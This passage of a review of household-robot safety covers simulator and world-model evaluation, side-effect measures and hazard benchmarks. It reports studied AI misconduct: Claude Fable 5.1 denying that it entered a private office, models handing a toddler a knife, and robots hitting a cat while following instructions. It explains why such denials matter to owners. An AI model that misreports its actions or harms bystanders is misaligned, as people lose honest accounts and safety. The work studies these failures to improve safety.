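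They evaluated eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into a lunch bag. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction varied the objects' positions and the wording, which included typing errors and other languages. Each predicted episode lasted eight seconds, and a person marked it as a success or a failure. The whole study, including tests in altered scenes, compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

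They measured agreement in two ways. The first is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues had introduced with SIMPLER:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order}\,]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 70%, 60% and 30%. Swapping the first two gives an MMRV of 0.07, while swapping the last two gives 0.20, because their real success rates are further apart. The second measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

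Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. Choromanski and colleagues then altered the scenes with an image editor, rebuilt them physically, and tested five of the policies in them. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a new background would matter more, and an unfamiliar target object would matter most. Across these conditions, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. Predicted success rates were lower than real ones in both the familiar and the altered scenes.

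They also searched for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes that contained a hazard. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the request, and where the policy had to act before anyone could tell whether it was safe. In one predicted video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand near the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed the lid without first removing a pair of scissors.

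When Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props, the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour. This is encouraging, but they give no counts, so the share of predicted accidents that would really happen is unknown. They also don't describe recreating scenes that the model predicted to be safe, which is where a planner would miss an accident. The tests with props confirmed what the policy would do but not how much damage it would cause, such as whether closing the lid would crack the screen.

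The model sometimes adds objects that were not in the scene, as in one predicted video where a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Choromanski and colleagues write that contact, especially with small objects, remains difficult to simulate. An added object has no starting position, so its displacement can't be measured, and a program that counts misplaced objects would count it as one the robot misplaced. The eight-second limit is also too short for any of the three plans for fetching a mug, the fastest of which takes 12 seconds.

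Later papers on video-based evaluators report closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its predictions for eight policies with a leaderboard of real trials and found a correlation of 0.989, with GPT-4o judging the predicted videos. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Another video model in the same test underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that such agreement depends on the policies tested. A new policy may reach unfamiliar states or exploit an error in the model, as planners do.

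### Evaluation in physics simulators

SIMPLER tests policies in a conventional physics simulator, with photographs of the real background pasted behind the simulated objects. Li and colleagues compared six policies on tasks such as picking up a drinks can and opening a drawer. The average MMRV was 0.056 and the average correlation was 0.924. When they randomised the scene's appearance instead of matching it to the real one, MMRV worsened to 0.143 and the correlation fell to 0.778.

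The simulator needed only rough physics to achieve this. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass, the gripper's friction and the drawer's friction, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the agreement with real robots remained good. This tolerance is convenient for ranking policies, but it also means that a good ranking is weak evidence of accurate physics. Whether the glass in the earlier example slides or falls depends on a friction value that might barely affect the ranking.

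A simulator that agrees well with reality on one set-up may not do so on another. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, cites a later study of five policies and 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real trials. Hickok built a simulated copy of a cheap tabletop arm and tested five policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality. These policies were trained without any real data from that set-up.

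| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, so the MMRV is zero. But the simulator overestimated every policy, whereas Veo underestimated them, so no single correction would work for all evaluators.

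### Scoring objects as well as images

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether predicted videos get physical details right. *WorldPhy* rates 13 models on six aspects of physical plausibility and finds that all struggle to stay plausible across different robot scenes. *WorldBench* tests properties such as the viscosity of liquids and finds shortcomings in every model it covers. Khose, Zhang and colleagues score invented objects separately from general video quality, because AI judges that give one overall verdict have biases that don't cancel out when their verdicts are combined.

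In *RoboPhys-3D*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why plausibility is a weak test. Their benchmark covers 50 simulated tasks and 5,000 episodes, with 50 measures that range from image sharpness to collisions. They reconstruct the generated and true videos in 3D by the same methods, so that reconstruction errors don't count against the model. The table gives two models' scores as a percentage of the true videos' scores.

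| Measure | Cosmos 3 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of contact and grasping, rated by an AI judge | 109% | 109% |
| Obedience to physical laws, rated by an AI judge | 101% | 100% |
| Finding the handled objects in the video | 61% | 33% |
| Paths of the objects and the gripper | 73% | 63% |
| Task success | 86% | 64% |

The AI judge rated contact in the generated videos as more realistic than in the true ones, although the generated objects were often missing or in the wrong place. Shang and colleagues' WorldArena also uses an AI judge to rate contact from 1 to 5. A designer who used such a judge to approve a robot's predictions would miss many of these errors.

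Even the object measures in RoboPhys-3D cover only part of what a side-effect penalty needs. The localisation measure covers the objects the robot is supposed to handle, not the objects around them. The collision measure converts the generated video into robot commands, runs them in a simulator and counts unintended contacts, so it tests whether the movement in the video is safe to carry out, not whether the video shows the collisions that would happen. A robot can also avoid collisions by doing very little. CogVideoX had the best collision score of the four models, but only 16% of the true videos' score for task success.

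Images may not contain enough information about contact. *WorldArena 2.0* adds predictions of touch, on the grounds that force and slip can't be reliably inferred from video.

RoboPhys-3D and WorldArena both take their true outcomes from RoboTwin, a simulation platform that has errors of its own. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports episodes in which a robot placed a can correctly in a basket and the can then shot out because of a simulator error. In one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step, while the robot wasn't touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, and immediately pushed the two apart.

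These errors were common in five tasks that involved putting objects in containers. One policy, LingBot-VA, failed 44 times on those tasks, and 40 of the failures contained such an error. With a corrected threshold in the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A displacement penalty would have counted each flying can as a severe side effect of the robot's action.

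Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in 300 resting positions inside the basket, without a robot. The can flew out in 91% of them under PhysX with RoboTwin's settings, and in 5% under MuJoCo, another physics engine. Li and colleagues had found that SIMPLER's results held up in a second simulator, but both of their simulators use PhysX, so that test couldn't reveal a disagreement between engines.

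### Success rates and disturbance

MMRV and correlation are usually calculated from success rates, so a simulator may score perfectly on both without anyone checking its predictions of side effects. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that one policy will succeed in 80% of trials and another in 60%. Its MMRV is 0, and would still be 0 if it predicted that the first policy would knock over a glass in 2% of trials when the real figure was 15%.

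Hickok's experiment comes closer to testing disturbance, because its definition of success limits how far other objects can move. When the robot has to put objects in a bin, it fails if the bin moves more than 1.3 cm. When it has to place an object beside or between others, it fails if any other object moves more than 2.5 cm.

The real bin is much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm pushes it more easily. Hickok attributes much of the policies' poor real performance on bin tasks to this difference. GR00T put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Side effects caused half of the best system's 16 real failures, with five from knocking the bin and three from moving another object. Despite the error in the bin's weight, the simulator ranked all five policies in the correct order.

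Neither Hickok's study nor the other hardware studies discussed here compare how far each object moved in simulation and in reality. The study of moving objects along given paths compares real and simulated tracking, but only for the object the robot is meant to move. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced contact with a hand without measuring its force. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work in which physics engines gave different results for recorded real impacts, which suggests that predictions of breakage would need their own tests.

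How much a mismatch matters depends on what the prediction is for. A developer who wants the policy that breaks the fewest glasses only needs a simulator that ranks policies correctly by breakages, rather than by successes. Checking a policy against a limit on breakages requires correct rates. If a simulator predicts one broken glass in 200 fetches and the real rate is one in 20, the policy will appear to meet a limit of one in 100 when it actually breaks five times that many, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly.

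A planner chooses between movements in one particular kitchen, so it needs accurate predictions for that kitchen as well as correct overall rates. In 67 of Hickok's 225 pairs of matched trials, the outcome differed between simulation and reality. In 57 of those, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, which is the more dangerous error for a planner that relies on its predictions.

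*Kairos* proposes comparing real and predicted outcomes from matched starting states, which would test such predictions directly. This is fairly easy for displacement but much harder for breakage. Five broken glasses in 45 real trials would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 24%, so 45 trials could not distinguish plan C's 10% risk from one twice as high.

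## What tests of household robots show

In some recent robots, a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT processes the camera images, selects actions and issues the commands, without a rollout or a displacement penalty. These models contain a lot of information about glasses, toddlers and hot pans, so one might expect them to protect a home without special instructions.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, presented both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.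 Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures and warn that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in real homes. The comparison between the two versions is more informative than the rates because both used the same models and situations. A good result in text is therefore weak evidence that a robot will behave well.

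A written description gives a model information that a robot would have to work out from camera images. If the text mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to decide whether a toddler should have a knife. A robot first has to recognise that the small figure by the sofa is a toddler. Suppose a model refuses whenever it recognises the toddler, but recognises the toddler in only 70% of scenes. It would answer perfectly in text but could still hand over the knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Better values or a longer list of household rules wouldn't help, because the model would be applying them to a scene it had misread. The original ASIMOV benchmark can't detect this problem because it grades written answers.

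The denial about the office is a different kind of failure, because the model knew or suspected where it had been. Such denials matter for side effects because an owner who was out of the room may have only the robot's account of what happened. If the robot denies having pushed the toaster, the owner has no reason to object, and the robot may take the owner's silence as permission.

### Hazards that models notice only when asked

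Misreading the image is only part of the problem. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which following a short instruction would cause harm. In one, the robot has to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. Twelve models from eight developers controlled the robot's arm with simple commands, such as picking up the object at a given point in the image. In a separate test, the same models saw each scene and instruction and only had to say whether following the instruction would be a safety risk.

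When asked about the cat, GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Failed for another reason | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
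| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 35.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Across all twelve models, 37.4% of episodes ended in harm. Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm, but only because it could hardly do anything with the robot arm. The gap between how well the models judge risk and how safely they act may be smaller than it looks. The models were asked directly about risk only for hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would score 100%.

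Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes using the short explanations the models wrote as they worked. In 48.7%, the explanations never mentioned the hazard or the victim. In 26.2%, they mentioned them but didn't identify a danger, for example describing a baby as a landmark for where to put something down. In 16.3%, they identified a danger, but the model went ahead anyway. In 8.7%, the model misperceived the scene, for example describing a lit burner as off.

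The models wrote each explanation after choosing their actions, so they may have detected hazards that their explanations omit. But they could usually identify the danger when asked about it. Much of the problem therefore seems to be what a model takes into account while acting, which a sharper camera wouldn't fix.

When no living thing was at risk, as with a vase or a lit burner, the models failed to mention the hazard in 70.0% of harmful episodes, compared with 15–17% when a baby or a kitten was at risk. They refused only 18.9% of the tasks that would damage property, compared with 27.3% of all the hazardous tasks.

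Adding a reminder to the prompt that the people and animals in the images are living beings modestly reduced the share of episodes with harm, from 37.4% to 30.4%. There is no obvious equivalent reminder for objects such as vases. Asking the models to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference.

Making a robot more capable can also make it more harmful. The vision-language-action (VLA) policy π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of episodes as released and in 34.6% after training on hazard-free demonstrations of similar tasks, because it could carry out more of the instructions. Both figures count dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, because the simulator can't represent fire or breakage.

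### Hazards that arise during a task

The hazardous tasks in LBJ-Bench cannot be completed safely, so a robot should always decline them. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of RoboHarm, a test of refusing dangerous requests that used real robot arms. Of those refusals, 20 came from one model on one task. Fetching a mug is different because a safe way to do it exists and the robot has to find it.

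IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this second ability. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), it has 161 household scenarios containing 388 safety risks, and it checks safety at each step as well as at the end. In one scenario, the agent has to clean a kitchen sink with an electric blender in it. In the unsafe plan, the agent soaps the sponge and wipes the sink, while in the safe plan it first moves the blender to the countertop.

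The displacement penalty that Ni and colleagues used would favour the wrong plan here. The blender isn't part of the stated task, so the penalty would apply to moving it half a metre but not to wiping around it. A penalty for lost options might favour the right plan, but only if it included the risk of ruining the blender or injuring someone.

The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agents tested on IS-Bench lacked awareness of hazards that appear as they work. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. The robot in the kitchen example could become safer by abandoning the mug, without learning to get past the glass.

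*CAPSafe* (2026) tested judgements about single actions separately from whole plans. Strong models could accurately detect unsafe actions when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but producing long plans that were both safe and successful remained difficult, especially around severe hazards. On average, 67% of the unsafe tasks involved a hazard during the work, 19% a hazard that remained afterwards, and 14% both.

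Given this breakdown, a measure that compares only the room before and after a task will miss hazards that occur in between. For example, a robot could carry a knife past a toddler and put it safely in a drawer, leaving the kitchen tidy. The planner therefore also has to check the intermediate states of each rollout, as a safety filter does.

*CAPSafe* also found that demonstrations of safe plans consistently increased the number of tasks the models completed safely, while abstract safety guidelines helped only the proprietary models. For a robot that runs on an open model, a few examples of safe plans may therefore help more than written rules.

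### Clutter that has to move

Even a robot that only has to cross a room may need to disturb something. In *MessyNav*, Llontop, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave a one-armed wheeled robot a destination and told it to handle any obstacles on the way. The robot could pick objects up, sweep them aside or go around them.

Before planning a route, MessyNav uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot can physically move each object in the camera image, given a gripper that can carry 3 kg, and whether it should. The model rules out moving an object if it is fragile, expensive, unstable or carefully arranged, if its contents could spill, or if moving it could damage the surroundings. It treats objects that belong together as one, so the robot may push an empty cart but not one carrying glassware.

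Llontop and colleagues tested this judgement on 217 objects in 100 photographs. An expert labelled 57% of the objects unsuitable for moving, so a robot that assumed it should move nothing would have been right that often. A rule that avoids everything taller than 20 cm was right 60% of the time. Fixed permissions for each category of object reached 66%, even when the list of categories came from the test photographs, while MessyNav reached 86%.

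The categories fail because whether a robot may move an object depends on the object's circumstances. For example, it may move a packaged extension cord but not one that is plugged in, and it may push loose toy blocks but not ones a child has built something with.

In 15 scenes set in a messy bedroom and a conference room, a trial counted as a success if the real robot reached its destination without an unsafe interaction.

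| Method | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Avoid everything taller than 20 cm | 2 of 15 |
| Fixed permission for each category | 4 of 15 |
| Let the model plan directly from the image | 6 of 15 |
| MessyNav | 10 of 15 |

The height rule comes closest to "disturb nothing", and it left the robot almost useless in clutter. The methods in the last two rows both used a vision-language model to plan, so the difference between them shows what the separate questions add, but with one trial per scene, a difference of four successes could be chance. In a larger test, people judged written plans for 55 scenes, 15 times each, and found MessyNav's plans acceptable in 62.4% of cases, compared with 55.4% for direct planning. This fits LBJ-Bench's finding that models detect more when prompted explicitly.

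The advantage reversed in night scenes, where MessyNav's plans were acceptable in 29.2% of cases and the direct plans in 44.2%. Llontop and colleagues suspect that poor light hides the details the judgement depends on. A household robot that works while its owners sleep would regularly face this problem.

The test is easier than a home in two ways. First, the expert's labels record what is safe to move and don't account for anyone's preferences. An owner might mind a harmless change, or be happy for the robot to move something the expert had marked as valuable. Second, the robot doesn't have to put anything back, so a typical plan includes only the first half of plan B. The robot pushes a suitcase to the left and drives to its destination without moving the suitcase back.

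### Changes that people make

A robot also has to decide what to do about changes it didn't cause. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboHD, a benchmark in which a simulated person shares a kitchen with the robot and interferes with its task. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without touching the person.

The interference caused most robots to fail. The best VLA policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 61.9% of the scenes without the person and 20.8% with the person present. The table shows its results with the person present, first without and then with direction from GPT-6.1 Sol. In one version, GPT-6.1 Sol regained control only after a command had finished, while in the other the command could be interrupted earlier.

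| What the person does | What the robot should do | Policy alone | No early interruption | Early interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in the robot's way | Wait or go around | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Moves an object the robot needs | Adapt to the new position | 7.1% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Closes a fridge, or turns on a tap or burner | Restore the earlier state or change the plan | 19.0% | 28.6% | 40.5% |
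| Works nearby | Carry on and keep clear | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |

In the second and third rows, the robot should treat a person's changes in opposite ways. If the person moves a plate, the robot should leave it in its new place and work with it there. A baseline fixed at the starting state would reward the robot for moving it back. But if the person closes the fridge while the robot still needs something from it, the robot has to reopen it, so it would fail this task if it never altered anything a person had done.

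RoboHD distinguishes these cases by what the robot's task requires, without accounting for what the person wants. The simulated person follows a script and has no goals. A real person who turns on a burner may be about to cook, and a robot that turns it off has then interfered, whatever its task requires. The benchmark also doesn't count disturbed objects, so a robot that backs into a shelf of glasses while moving away from the person can still succeed.

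TRIP, the system Chen and colleagues developed, interrupts the robot with small monitoring programs called tripwires. Each time GPT-6.1 Sol issues a command, it also writes a tripwire that runs while the robot moves. The tripwire might use a small vision-language model to locate the person, combine the result with distance measurements and stop the robot if the person comes within 30 cm. GPT-6.1 Sol then reassesses the scene and writes a new tripwire to suit its next decision. When it had to keep its first tripwire throughout, the share of episodes without contact fell from 81.3% to 61.3%, no better than without early interruption.

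Much of the tripwires' benefit comes from their speed. On the real robot, a tripwire check took 0.24 seconds on average, while a new decision by the large model took 4.3 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 12 cm during the check and more than 2 m during the decision. In tests where people blocked a real arm or moved its target, the robot hung up a mug or a towel in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires and in 5 of 40 without early interruption.

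A tripwire could also monitor a glass near the robot's path and stop the arm when the glass begins to move. Chen and colleagues list displacement of a target object as one thing a tripwire can monitor, but they didn't test this on bystander objects.

### What counts as acceptable outside the laboratory

Safety standards give manufacturers less guidance about protecting belongings than about protecting people. ISO 13482, the 2014 international standard for personal-care robots, covers mobile robots that fetch and carry in the home. It deals mainly with hazards to people and extends to domestic animals and property where appropriate. A revision broadens it to service robots in general. Under either version, manufacturers assess and reduce the risks of their own robots, so much of the judgement about which belongings need protection is left to them.

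Chang and colleagues encountered this imbalance when they looked for household hazards to simulate. They started from two documents, a British system for rating housing safety and an international guide to child safety, which list only causes of injury to people. A third, ISO/IEC Guide 51, also counts damage to property as harm. They used home insurance surveys to list what gets damaged in homes.

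None of this settles whether a robot may push a toaster 20 cm along a counter. Plan A leaves the toaster undamaged, so it causes no harm as Guide 51 defines it. Plan C may break a glass, so it carries a risk of harm, but the guide sets no limit on how often a glass may break. It defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and people have had little time to form a view about the risk of household robots breaking glasses.

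Small error rates add up quickly in a home. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as a missed grasp that has to be repeated. If one mistake in 1,000 broke something, the robot would cause a breakage every ten days on average, or about 37 a year.

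To bring that down to one a year, the robot could become reliable enough to get 99.97% of its movements right. Or it could still make 100 mistakes a day but do less damage, by keeping its distance from the glass and moving slowly where it can't. Specifying acceptable side effects helps with the second approach, which doesn't require a nearly perfect robot.

In the European Union, manufacturers may have to pay for things that household robots break. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage that a defective product does to a consumer's property, without proof of negligence. It treats software as a product. It also removes the 1985 directive's exclusion of property damage below 500 euros, which would have ruled out a claim for almost any single household accident.

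However, the owner generally has to show that the robot was defective, meaning it didn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. The directive sets no numerical threshold for this. A robot that breaks a glass on every tenth fetch would surely fall short, but one that breaks a glass a year might not, since people break glasses too. In that case, the loss falls on the owner or their insurer. Developers' warnings may also affect what an owner can expect. For instance, Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini Robotics ER 2 and property damage would apply in most kitchens.
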